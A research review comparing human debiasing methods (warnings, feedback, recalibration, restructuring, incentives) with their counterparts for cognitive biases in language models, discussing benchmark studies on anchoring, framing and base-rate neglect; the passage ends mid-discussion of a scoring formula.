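# Human debiasing research as a guide to correcting biased reasoning in language models

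## What counts as a bias in a person's reasoning and in a language model's?

Debiasing is the attempt to reduce systematic errors in judgment. Psychologists took it up in the 1970s, after Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people rely on mental shortcuts that usually serve them well but sometimes mislead them in predictable ways. Since then, researchers have tried warnings, thinking procedures, training games, clearer problem formats, redesigned choices and averaging answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make some of the same errors on similar questions, and developers are trying similar remedies on them. The research on people is about fifty years old and the research on models only a few, so the older work could help predict which remedies will work on models, but only where people and models have the same faults.

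### Standards, coherence and noise

*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) defines a bias as a deviation from an objective standard, such as probability theory. Under this definition, we can call an answer biased only if we say what a right answer would look like.

One such standard is coherence, which requires that a person's answers not contradict each other. Someone who gives a 30% chance that Maria is a nurse and a 40% chance that she is a nurse who cycles has broken this standard, because every nurse who cycles is a nurse. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, and we can spot it without knowing anything about Maria. Another standard is accuracy, which requires that answers match the facts. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Ayton and Pascoe (1995), in *Bias in human judgement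 under uncertainty?*, point out that incoherent probabilities cannot be systematically accurate, but coherent ones can be wrong throughout. For example, a gambler whose probabilities for a horse race add up to 100% can still lose every bet.

Bias also differs from noise, which is random error. Suppose a delivery takes ten days, and a clerk estimates the time on four occasions as 8, 12, 9 and 11 days. These estimates are noisy but unbiased, because they scatter around the right average. Estimates of 6, 7, 6 and 7 days would scatter less but be biased, because they are all too low. Experts' judgments contain plenty of noise. Ayton and Pascoe cite research in which doctors disagreed with their own earlier judgments as well as with each other.

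Three biases recur in this report. Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant or arbitrary starting number on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

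Framing is the effect of wording on a judgment when the information stays the same. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, offer a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The second sounds better, but the first has the higher success rate, at 89%.

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Tversky and Kahneman told one group of subjects that a personality sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. They asked both groups how likely the person was to be an engineer. When the sketch fitted both professions equally well, the right answers were 70% for the first group and 30% for the second, but both groups said 50%. With no sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

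The same experiment provides a test even when the sketch favors one profession. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person is an engineer equal the odds in the pool multiplied by a factor for how strongly the sketch points to engineers. That factor is the same for both groups, so it cancels when their odds are divided, and the odds in the first group should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times those in the second. For one engineer-like sketch, Ayton and Pascoe give average answers of 50% and 55%, so the odds differ by a factor of only 1.2.

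### How to measure a bias in a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting text, most of it written by people. They then fine-tune the model, changing the weights further with selected examples or rewards, and often with human ratings. Human biases may enter at either stage. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. When a user supplies a prompt, the model calculates probabilities for what comes next. Software then draws at random from those probabilities, a step called sampling, so the same prompt can produce "40%" on one run and "45%" on the next. Before answering, a model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones.

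The usual way to measure a bias in a language model is with paired prompts, two versions of a question, one with the biasing element and one without. The difference between the answers measures the bias. Models are easier to test this way than people, who remember the first version when they see the second, because an experimenter can present each version in a fresh conversation with no trace of the other.

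In an invented example, a prompt asks a model what share of a marketing budget should go to social media. Over twenty runs, the model's answers average 40% and range from 35% to 45%. When the experimenter adds the question "Is it more than 80%?", the average rises to 52%. With 10% in place of 80%, it falls to 31%. The anchors are 70 points apart and the average answers are 21 points apart, which gives a score of 21/70, or 0.30. A score of 0 would mean that the anchor had no effect, and 1 that the answers moved with it point for point. The wheel-of-fortune experiment scores 20/55, or about 0.36, on this measure. Repeated runs matter here too, because with one run of each prompt, a gap of eight points could be due to scatter alone.

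### What the large tests found

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built 30,000 paired tests of this kind, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, and ran them on 20 models of the time. In one anchoring pair, a marketing manager must allocate a budget, and the biased version starts with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with a positive score meaning that the model's answer shifted in the same direction as a person's typically would. Framing averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39, though anchoring ranged from 0.67 in Claude 3 Haiku to −0.05 in WizardLM-2 7B, a small model. All 30 biases appeared in at least some models.

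As a control, Malberg and colleagues tested a program that picked options at random. It scored about zero on every bias, as it should. But when they ignored the signs of the scores and averaged their sizes, the random program came out at 0.54, higher than any real model, because averaging unsigned scores counts noise as bias.

Knipper and colleagues ran the largest test by number of responses, collecting almost 2.9 million from 45 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. Models gave the answer that fits the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. That range is hard to interpret because the score counts biased choices without subtracting those made on a control version of the question. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the biased one half the time.

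In newer tests, models' biases look less like human ones. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) ran 30 of Malberg's items, five for each of six biases, on seven later models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven still showed anchoring, with an average score of 0.16. The framing score was −0.34, reliably the reverse of the human effect. Confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing course because of what one has already put into it) also ran opposite to the human direction in every model, but five items each are too few to establish those reversals. The models showed no availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

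The change in the framing score from 0.41 to −0.34 on items from the same benchmark is hard to interpret. The models, the scoring formula and the number of runs per question all changed, and Kraishan did not test any of Malberg's original models with the new procedure. The reversal looks alike in seven models from four developers, so it could come from something the models share or from something in those five items. The anchoring result is safer to rely on because it agrees with the earlier work.

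The newest large test is a single-author preprint, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Jhang collected about 22,000 answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two effort settings, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Base-rate neglect had almost disappeared. One set of problems described a test that catches 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. With base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the right answers are about 8%, 50% and 79%, and every model came close. But these problems stated their figures plainly. In a follow-up that embedded the numbers in a story, Qwen3-8B was off by an average of 30 percentage points, over only four problems.

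Anchoring varied widely between models. Jhang used numbers one and a half times too high or too low and presented them as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. On the 0-to-1 scale above (computed on logarithms), Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b about 0.04. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low, but GPT-6.1 Sol could already give many of the true values in a pilot, and an anchor has little effect when the answer is known.

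### Missing, reversed and unfamiliar biases

Jhang also found a reversal in hindsight bias. People who learn how something turned out tend to overstate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an outcome a lower probability when they were told it and instructed to set it aside than when they had not seen it. The shift was small, and Jhang does not claim to know the cause. In 2024, Malberg and colleagues had already found that, on average, models showed the reverse of two human biases, favoring change in both: status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, and the disposition effect, investors' habit of selling what has gained and keeping what has lost.

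Sometimes a language model shows a human bias, but more weakly than people do. Jhang cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

Models also make errors that don't clearly fit the catalog of human biases. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one study in which models' irrational errors on mathematical questions were unlike people's, and another in which models failed differently from children. Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five weighted estimates instead of one pushed its answers more than ten points further below 100%.

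This limits how well human debiasing methods can work on a model. If a model doesn't neglect base rates on a given kind of problem, a lesson in base rates won't improve its answers and may make them worse. If its framing effect is the opposite of the human one, a remedy that pushes answers away from the human error will push the model further from neutral. So the first step is to measure the size and direction of the bias in the specific model.

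### Are these really errors?

Some psychologists have long argued that many laboratory biases are sensible responses to odd questions. Fischhoff (1985), in *Prejudices about Bias*, lists the proposal of other standards of optimality among the standard criticisms of the field. Ayton and Pascoe describe how critics have defended two opposite mistakes. In the 1960s, experimenters drew colored chips from bags and found that people changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. Critics replied that caution is a good habit because evidence outside the laboratory is often redundant. You learn a lot about who is playing today from the first football fan you see in a blue scarf, and hardly anything more from the second. Kahneman and Tversky then found people making the opposite mistake with the engineers and lawyers. Critics replied that the experimenters had told subjects the sketches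 were drawn at random but had picked them to fit the stereotypes, so anyone who suspected this had good reason to ignore the stated 70–30 split. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues let subjects draw the sketches from an urn themselves, the subjects stopped neglecting the split.

But some answers are wrong even on a charitable reading of the question. Ayton and Pascoe also describe a study in which physicians were told that a patient had a 1% chance of breast cancer before an X-ray, and were given the test's error rates. Asked for the chance of cancer after a positive result, most said about 75%, but the right answer was just under 8%. They had confused the chance that a patient with cancer tests positive with the chance that a patient who tests positive has cancer.

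The objection is, if anything, stronger for models. A manager who asks whether to allocate more than 87% of a budget has hinted that 87% is reasonable, and a helpful assistant might well take the hint. Some of Knipper and colleagues' examples are even more doubtful. One describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in a shirt and dress pants, and counts it as bias to guess that the one in dress pants is the therapist, even though clothes are evidence about jobs. Another counts it as bias to choose a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average, although disliking risk breaks no rule of probability. Kraishan's large loss-aversion score has the same problem in reverse because, as Kraishan notes, a reasoner who simply maximized the average payoff would produce it.

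The best reply is to choose tests where the standard is hard to dispute. A number from a random generator carries no information about the length of a river, so any influence it has on an estimate of that length is an error. Jhang also presented the same numbers as coming from a reliable source, in which case giving them some weight can be reasonable. A good remedy should reduce the first effect without changing the second. Without such a standard, a remedy's score means very little. A model trained to call the two strangers equally likely to be the therapist would look less biased on that item but would guess wrong more often.

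## What kinds of remedy have been tried on people, and what matches each in a model?

The choice of remedy depends on what causes the bias. Fischhoff's 1982 chapter *Debiasing*, first issued as a technical report in 1981, sorts remedies by whether the fault might lie in the task, the person judging, or the fit between the two. His full list appears in *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' 1983 final report on a research project for the US Office of Naval Research.

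### Fischhoff's classification

If people state too much confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions, the task may have been unfair to them. In that case, the researcher can raise the stakes, clarify the instructions, discourage second-guessing, offer a better way to respond, or ask fewer questions.

People may also have understood the task differently from the researcher. They may have pursued another goal, taken a word in another sense, or drawn a distinction the researcher overlooked. For example, critics of the engineers-and-lawyers experiment said that subjects had good reason to doubt that the draw was random.

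Fischhoff's list also allows for tasks that nobody could do well. Kadane and Lichtenstein, in a paper for the same project, asked when someone with perfectly coherent probabilities should expect them to match the facts. If she learns each outcome before making her next judgment, she always should. Without that feedback, she should expect it only if she regards the events as independent. For example, a forecaster might give each of ten firms a 70% chance of failing when all ten depend on whether there is a recession. She should then expect nearly all or nearly none of them to fail, rather than about seven. The same problem arises when a researcher tests a model on forecasts of events that share a cause. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that efforts to train people to match their probabilities to the facts were misplaced, but they did not think their result overturned the evidence that people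 are overconfident.

Fischhoff listed four steps for correcting "perfectible judges", people whose judgment is at fault but can improve: warn them of the problem, describe it, give them personal feedback, and train them at length. A warning might be "People are often too sure of their answers." A description adds that people who claim to be certain are right only about 80% of the time. Personal feedback tells someone how often she is right when she claims to be certain, and training repeats the cycle many times.

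For judges who can't improve, the remaining options are to replace them, recalibrate their answers, or plan on error. To recalibrate is to correct the answers afterward with a formula. In one typical pattern that Perceptronics reports, the share of correct answers rises only from 50% to 80% as confidence rises from 50% to 100%. If the relationship is a straight line, each point of confidence above 50% is worth 0.6 points of accuracy:

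corrected confidence = 50% + 0.6 × (stated confidence − 50%)

The formula lowers a stated confidence of 100% to 80%, and 75% to 65%. It holds only for questions of similar difficulty, because overconfidence grows as questions get harder. On easy questions, the formula would push confidence too low. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, had already proposed procedures for correcting experts' intuitive forecasts.

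Planning on error means leaving the biased judgment uncorrected and limiting the damage, for example by adding two weeks to a builder's schedule. The Behavioural Insights Team's decision-making guide *Stay calibrated* (2025) has a similar aim. It recommends training people to judge how sure they should be, so that they can make good decisions despite their biases.

In Fischhoff's last category, people may have the knowledge and ability they need, but the usual way of posing the problem doesn't bring them out, so he faults neither the task nor the judge. The researcher can restructure the problem by wording it differently, or by asking people to write down what they know, search for evidence against their answer, split the problem into parts, or consider other situations. Fischhoff also listed relying on experts in the subject and teaching people from childhood as educational remedies.

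An experiment from the same project shows how restructuring can work. Suppose 80% of patients with some disease have a cough. A doctor can't use this figure to judge whether a coughing patient has the disease until she knows what percentage of people without the disease also cough. If that figure is also 80%, the cough isn't evidence either way. Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff found that only half of their subjects wanted the second figure when asked whether a hypothesis was valid. More wanted it when asked whether the hypothesis or its opposite was true. When given both figures, most subjects understood roughly how to compare them.

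### What worked against overconfidence and hindsight bias

Fischhoff used his classification to review the published studies of two biases, overconfidence and hindsight bias. Overconfidence was widespread. In a typical study, people were on average 80% sure of their answers but were right 65% of the time. They did even worse when asked for a range that they were 98% sure contained the true figure, with 20% to 50% of the true figures falling outside their ranges.

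Two methods reduced overconfidence. Intensive training with personal feedback worked in the laboratory and seemed to explain the good record of weather forecasters. Making people give reasons why their preferred answer might be wrong also worked. Warnings, appeals to be careful, clearer instructions and higher stakes made no difference. Knowing a lot about the subject didn't help either, unless people had also had training in judgment. There were fewer studies of hindsight bias, but there too listing reasons helped and urging people to try harder did not.

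The project's own experiments weakened the case that the task itself causes overconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 71 people 200 general-knowledge questions. About half of them first read a long explanation of probability and of how the researchers would score them, but they were just as overconfident as the others. In another study, having subjects sort questions into piles by how much they knew before assigning a probability to each pile made almost no difference. In three further experiments, people predicted elections, sporting events and other outcomes due in the following month, and were about as overconfident as they had been about past facts of similar difficulty.

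One experiment is a reason for caution about the successes. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put 500 questions to 12 untrained people, 15 people trained a year earlier, and 8 academics who studied overconfidence. The untrained people were overconfident, and the trained group did somewhat better. The academics overcorrected and were underconfident. Perceptronics gives two accounts of whether the academics were better at telling the questions they knew from the ones they didn't. In one they were slightly better, in the other no better, and in both they fell well short of the ideal.

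A correction can therefore fix the average without improving the judgment behind it. Someone who gets 60 out of 100 questions right could state 60% confidence every time. Her average confidence would match her accuracy, but her ratings wouldn't help identify the 40 wrong answers. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suspected that even the successful methods might work partly because subjects took them as a hint to lower their numbers. A prompt that makes a model sound less certain could likewise lower its stated confidence without improving its judgment, so a test should check whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

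### Later ways of dividing the remedies

Larrick (2004), in *Debiasing*, divides remedies into three types: motivational, cognitive and technological. Motivational remedies give people a reason to try harder, such as payment or having to justify a decision. Cognitive remedies change how people think, for example through statistics lessons. Technological remedies hand part of the work to a formula, a computer or a formal method of analysis. Soma and Tsuzuki (2014), in *Recent trends in research on decision making with respect to debiasing*, use nearly the same division.

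Soll and colleagues reduce Fischhoff's scheme to two approaches, modifying the person and modifying the environment. Their main example is saving for retirement. Many people save too little because they think investments grow in a straight line, when the returns also earn returns. An employer could modify the person by teaching the rule of 72, which says that the number of years money takes to double is about 72 divided by the percentage interest rate, or 12 years at 6%.

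An employer could also change the environment to prompt better thinking, such as by showing employees a graph of how savings grow, or to make better thinking unnecessary. The Save More Tomorrow plan does the latter by taking extra contributions only out of future pay raises, so employees don't see the drop in pay they dislike.

The same remedy can fall into different categories. Fischhoff listed higher stakes as a cure for an unfair task, Larrick counts incentives as motivational, and Soll and colleagues treat them as part of the environment. The line between person and environment also shifts with models. Most prompting modifies the environment, in the sense that it leaves the model's weights as they were, and only retraining modifies the reasoner. When a teacher tells a student to look for reasons against her first answer, the student may remember the advice for years. When a user gives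 a model the same instruction, the next conversation begins without it. A developer can add the instruction to every conversation automatically, but the weights still don't change.

### Matching the remedies to models

The table below gives the nearest model counterpart for each remedy. A match is close if an experimenter could apply much the same procedure to a person and a model, and loose if the procedures look alike but work differently or last for different lengths of time. Even a close match may not produce the same result. The first twenty rows follow Fischhoff's list, with his four ways of misunderstanding a task combined in one row, and the last two come from Soll and colleagues.

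| Remedy for people | Counterpart in a model | Match | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes | Promise of a reward, or mention of high stakes, in the prompt | Loose | A person can collect the reward, but a model gets only the sentence |
| Clarify the instructions | Clearer prompt | Close | Ambiguous wording can mislead both |
| Discourage second-guessing | Statement that the question has no hidden purpose | Close | Both can respond to a supposed hint instead of the question |
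| Use a better way to respond | Different output format, such as a number instead of a phrase | Close | Only the form of the answer changes |
| Ask fewer questions | Fresh conversation for each question | Loose | People tire; in a model, the risk is that earlier answers influence later ones |
| Show that the subject misunderstood the task, or that it was impossible | Reworded prompts that check for another reading or missing information | Close | The researcher examines the test, whoever takes it |
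| Warn of the bias | Warning sentence in the prompt | Close | The same sentence works for both |
| Describe the bias | Explanation of its direction and size in the prompt | Close | The same text works for both |
| Give personal feedback | Scores for the model's earlier answers in the prompt | Loose | A person may remember them, but a new conversation starts without them |
| Train at length | Fine-tuning on corrected examples or rewards | Loose | Fine-tuning changes the weights directly, and every copy of the model gets the change |
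| Replace the judge | Calculator, computer code or statistical formula | Close | The tool takes over the same step |
| Recalibrate the answers | Formula applied to the model's stated probabilities | Close | The formula needs only past answers and outcomes |
| Plan on error | Safety margins or human review | Close | The safeguard is outside the reasoner |
| Make knowledge explicit | Prompt to list relevant facts first | Close | The same instruction works for both |
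| Search for contrary evidence | Prompt for reasons the answer could be wrong | Close | The same instruction works for both |
| Split the problem into parts | Separate prompt for each part | Close | The same arithmetic combines the parts |
| Consider other situations | Prompt that asks about other possible outcomes | Close | The same question works for both |
| Word the problem differently | Reworded prompt | Close | The same text works for both |
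| Rely on experts in the subject | Model specialized in the subject | Loose | Experts learn partly from the results of their decisions, while a specialized model may only have seen more text |
| Educate from childhood | Different pretraining data | Loose | Both come early, but pretraining teaches text prediction, not a course of lessons |
| Avoid deciding when tired, hungry or angry | None | Absent | The weights are the same at midnight as at noon |
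| Commit in advance to resist temptation | None for a single answer | Absent | The answer involves no choice between pleasure now and benefit later |

Asking people for reasons against their answer and training them with feedback were the two remedies that did best in Fischhoff's review. The first closely matches prompting a model for reasons against its answer, so the human results give a reasonable first guess about what the prompt will do. The second only loosely matches fine-tuning, which changes a model in a way that no teacher can change a student, so the human results are a less direct guide there.

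Replacing the judge also has a close match in language models, and it has a strong record with people. Soll and colleagues report that simple equations beat expert judgment in many settings. A university choosing graduate students, for example, can add up scores for grades, test results and letters of recommendation. Equations like this beat experts even when every factor gets the same weight. An equation fitted to an expert's past judgments can also beat that expert, because it applies her rule without her random variation.

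Many models can now use a calculator or write and run code. On the breast-cancer problem, a model could pass the 1% base rate and the test's error rates to a short program that applies Bayes' rule. That would prevent arithmetic errors, but the model still has to pick the right numbers and formula. If it leaves out the base rate, the answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Soll and colleagues similarly caution that the equations people use are only as good as the factors they include and can fail badly when circumstances change.

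### Incentives and accountability

Paying people helps when their problem is a lack of effort. Soll and colleagues cite studies in which payments helped people lose weight, quit smoking and exercise more. Payments do much less for errors with other causes. A doctor who mixes up the two probabilities in the breast-cancer problem can still get the wrong answer if she is paid to check her arithmetic. People put extra effort into the method they already have, so it helps only if that method is right. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment for accuracy did not reduce the wheel of fortune's effect on people's estimates. Larrick likewise finds that incentives and accountability do little for people who lack the skills to do better.

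Payment can even make judgments worse. Soll and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people had a reliable formula to use. Those who could earn money for accuracy were more likely to try to improve on the formula with their own ideas, and they did worse than those who weren't offered money. Something similar can happen in the stock market, where luck plays a large part. Investors with more at stake may search harder for patterns, find some that aren't there, and do worse than if they had relied on long-run averages.

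Accountability, or expecting to explain decisions to others, can help people ignore sunk costs (money they have already spent and can't get back). A manager who knows that sunk costs shouldn't affect her decision may apply that principle more carefully if she has to defend a failing project to her board. If she doesn't know it, she may just prepare a better defense of the project.

Users can imitate both remedies in a prompt by promising a model a tip or telling it that the answer matters. Claude Tips' *Raise the Stakes for Higher Quality Output*, an anonymous page of advice for users of Anthropic's model Claude, claims that Claude adjusts its effort to how much seems to be at stake. It suggests telling the model that a senior audience will judge the result harshly. This advice is not evidence that the method reduces bias. The suggested prompt also asks for defensible claims, specific recommendations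 and no filler, so any improvement might come from those instructions rather than the stakes.

A model never collects the tip, so the promise can affect its answer only as text. The promise might help if similar sentences tended to come before careful work in the model's training text. The model might then write out more of its reasoning and use a rule it would otherwise have skipped. But a promise of $200 adds no information about the rules a problem requires, such as Bayes' rule. If the human results also apply to models, high-stakes prompts should help most on problems a model already sometimes gets right and do little on problems it always gets wrong.

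The closer counterpart to paying people is the reward that developers use in fine-tuning. They score a model's answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many examples, this can build a skill the model rarely showed before, whereas a one-time payment can't build a skill in a person. The result depends on which answers developers reward. If human raters give higher scores to answers that sound confident, fine-tuning on their ratings will make the model more overconfident.

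An experimenter could test a high-stakes prompt on the marketing-budget question from the previous section, where the invented anchoring score was 0.30. She would rerun the high-anchor and low-anchor versions with one added sentence, "The board will review this figure." The score could fall, or it could rise if the model treats the number in the question as the figure the board prefers. Any extra text might change the answers, so to tell whether the stakes mattered, she would also need a version with a sentence of similar length that mentions no stakes.

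## Does warning a reasoner about a bias reduce it?

Of the remedies on Fischhoff's list, a warning requires the least effort, and it is one of the easiest to try on a model. Warnings have mostly failed with people, but the standard explanation for why helps predict which warnings might work better with a model.

### Warnings given to people

Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, tested warnings against a form of hindsight bias, the feeling of having known a fact all along. In three experiments, about 320 people answered questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In the first experiment, one group of 80 people chose answers and stated how likely each answer was to be right. A second group of 40 saw the correct answers marked and had to respond as they would have without that help. The second group gave the correct answer a higher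 probability than the first group did on 19 of 25 questions.

Knowing the answers also affected memory, though less. Half of the 80 participants later saw the answers and tried to recall their own responses. They misremembered 79 of their choices, and in 52 of those cases they recalled a wrong answer as a right one. The other half, who never saw the answers, misremembered 86 choices and made this error in 40 of them.

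Fischhoff then tried to remove the effect. He urged some people to consider their judgments more carefully, and told others about the bias and how they might avoid it. Neither made any appreciable difference. He thought this was because people fit a new fact into what they already know as soon as they hear it, usually without noticing, and can't easily undo this. His best advice, for which he had no evidence, was to ask yourself whether you would have believed the opposite answer.

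Explaining what good calibration means worked no better than explaining the bias. In the 71-person experiment described in the previous section, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981, *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*) used three typed pages of instructions. These compared a good judge to a thermometer, whose readings always mean the same thing, and described the records of two imaginary people. Paul's confidence matched his accuracy at every level. Baruch was right 60% of the time when he said 50%, and 80% of the time when he said 100%. People who read the long version were overconfident by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 9 for those who read a short version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The example may not have helped much because Baruch was underconfident at some levels and overconfident at others, so his record gave readers no reason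 to lower their own confidence.

Anchoring has also proved hard to reduce. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) found in five studies that an uninformative number can influence people's estimates even when they aren't asked to compare the two, provided they pay enough attention to the number. A warning could therefore strengthen the effect by drawing attention to the number.

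*When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* reports that neither warnings nor payments had reduced anchoring in earlier research, and argues that anchoring has more than one cause. A person asked to estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100°C and adjust down. Adjusting from a number she thought of herself takes effort, so a warning could prompt her to keep adjusting. This argument doesn't extend to a number that someone else supplies, and the paper's two experiments found that warnings and payments affected the two cases differently. An anchor in a user's prompt belongs to the second case, because the user supplies it to the model.

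### What a correction requires

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out four conditions for correcting a bias. A person has to be aware of the influence, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her response to change it. Suppose a teacher's fondness for a student adds two marks to his essay. If she doesn't realize this, she won't correct the grade. If she does realize it but overestimates the effect and takes off five marks, his grade ends up three marks too low.

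A warning mainly makes people more aware of a bias, and only in a general way. In his first hindsight study, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), Fischhoff found that people were largely unaware of how knowing an outcome had changed their perceptions. Someone who has heard of hindsight bias may still not notice it on a particular question. She also can't go back to not knowing the outcome, so she has to guess how much to lower her estimate.

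Awareness in a model can simply mean that the warning affects the computation behind its answer, and even a clear effect inside the model doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The classifier correctly identified whether a prompt contained a debiasing instruction more than 99% of the time, even from the model's earliest layers. But the same kind of instruction often didn't improve the answers, as described below.

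Motivation matters less for models than for people. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, so an instruction to avoid a bias may change a model's answer in cases where a person wouldn't make the effort. For the same reason, the model may overcorrect and change answers that were already right.

The direction and size of a bias are easier to find in a model than in a person, because an experimenter can measure both with paired prompts. In the marketing-budget example, the high anchor raised the average answer by 12 points. A user could warn the model that "questions like this have raised your estimates by about 12 points," but someone who knows the shift that precisely could subtract 12 points from the model's answer instead.

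A model's control over its response is limited in much the same way as a person's. It can output any number, but an anchor in the prompt remains an input to the calculation however the warning is worded. However, the user can start a new conversation without the anchor, whereas a person can't erase it from memory.

### Reminders for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Yasuaki Sumita, Koh Takeuchi and Hisashi Kashima tested two short instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They borrowed both from crowdsourcing, in which researchers pay people online to label data. With AwaRe, short for "awareness reminder", they named a bias and asked the model to be aware of it while answering. With SoPro, short for "social projection", they asked the model to answer as it believes most people would.

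The models acted as judges, choosing the better of two answers to a question. The answers came from 16 language models, and each judge compared every pair on 50 questions. It saw each pair twice, with one change the second time, making 12,000 judgments per bias. One of the six biases was the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow majority opinion. The prompt stated that 80% of people preferred one answer, and on the second run that they preferred the other. The score was the share of pairs in which the model sided with the supposed majority both times. A judge that ignored the majority would score 0, and one that chose at random would score 0.25.

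AwaRe lowered the bandwagon score from 0.524 to 0.260 in GPT-3.5 and from 0.214 to 0.142 in GPT-4. Asking the models to give reasons lowered the scores less, to 0.368 and 0.165. But GPT-3.5's score of 0.260 is about what random choice would produce, so it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had started judging the answers on their merits.

SoPro raised GPT-3.5's score to 0.955 and GPT-4's to 0.255. This makes sense because SoPro's instruction turned the biasing sentence into evidence. If a user asks which answer most people would choose and also states that 80% of people prefer the first, the reasonable reply is the first. AwaRe instead marked the biasing sentence as something to discount.

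The reminder did much less to reduce order bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of its position. GPT-3.5 favored the first answer and GPT-4 slightly favored the second, so a warning based on people's usual preference for the first option would have pushed GPT-4 further toward the second. AwaRe did not specify which position to guard against, but it still made GPT-4 favor the second more strongly. With the reminder, the share of pairs on which GPT-4 chose the second position in both orders rose from 9.0% to 11.0%, and the share on which it chose the first in both orders fell from 6.2% to 4.3%. The total hardly changed, from 15.2% to 15.3%, so GPT-4 was no more consistent.

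AwaRe's effects on the other biases were small or mixed. It changed GPT-4's slight preference for longer answers into an even slighter preference for shorter ones, but strengthened GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers. Both models already ignored irrelevant remarks, such as a statement that one system likes apples, so there was almost no bias to remove. Sumita and colleagues conclude that AwaRe mitigates bias, but the bandwagon effect was the only bias it greatly reduced in both models. They also note that users have to know in advance which bias to name.

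### What "backfires" means in CogBias

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024. They left reasoning models to future work. They sorted biases into four families and wrote a different instruction for each. Their "debiasing effect" compares scores with and without the instruction on prompts that contain the biasing element. A positive number means the score was better with the instruction.

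| Family | Biasing element | Added instruction | What the score rewards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | For example, news of a rival's failure before a forecast | Think carefully, use only objective facts, and weigh all options fairly | Giving the same answer as without the biasing element | −4.4 |
| Information processing | The order of two answers | Order is random and irrelevant, so judge only the content | Correct choices; choices that don't depend on position | −1.1; −0.9 |
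| Social | A chance to apply a stereotype | Use only the given facts, avoid stereotypes, and answer "unknown" if unsure | Answering that the facts don't settle the question | +5.9 |
| Response | The order of options in an opinion question | Options are in random order (and the researchers rearranged them) | Choices that don't depend on position | +40.5 |

Huang and colleagues describe the judgment result as backfiring, but they measure "accuracy" as agreement with the model's own answer to the plain question, which had neither the biasing element nor the instruction. Suppose a model gives a product launch a 60% chance of success, and its answer is still 60%, and so counted as correct, after it reads that a rival's launch succeeded. If adding an instruction to think carefully lowers the answer to 50%, the new answer counts as an error. But the instruction might have lowered the answer to the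 plain question to 50% too, in which case the rival's success still had no effect. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a fourth prompt, with the instruction but without the biasing element.

So "backfires" means that the instruction made models less likely to repeat their original answers, which doesn't show that their answers became more biased or less accurate. The average also combines very different results for different biases. Agreement with the original answers fell from 42.8% to 21.8% for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to rewards that come soon, and from 82.4% to 62.8% for the disposition effect, but rose from 17.7% to 24.3% for framing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may interfere with useful rules of thumb in financial questions, but it may have changed the models' answers to those questions whether or not they contained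 the biasing element.

The two improvements are also hard to credit to a warning. In the response family, the researchers changed the order of the options when they added the note. One question asks whether living standards will get better, stay the same or get worse. A model that always answers "get better" picks the first option in the original prompt and the last in the rearranged one. Its score would change even if it ignored the note. The scoring formula adds another problem:

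position independence = 1 − 2 × |share of first options chosen − 0.5|

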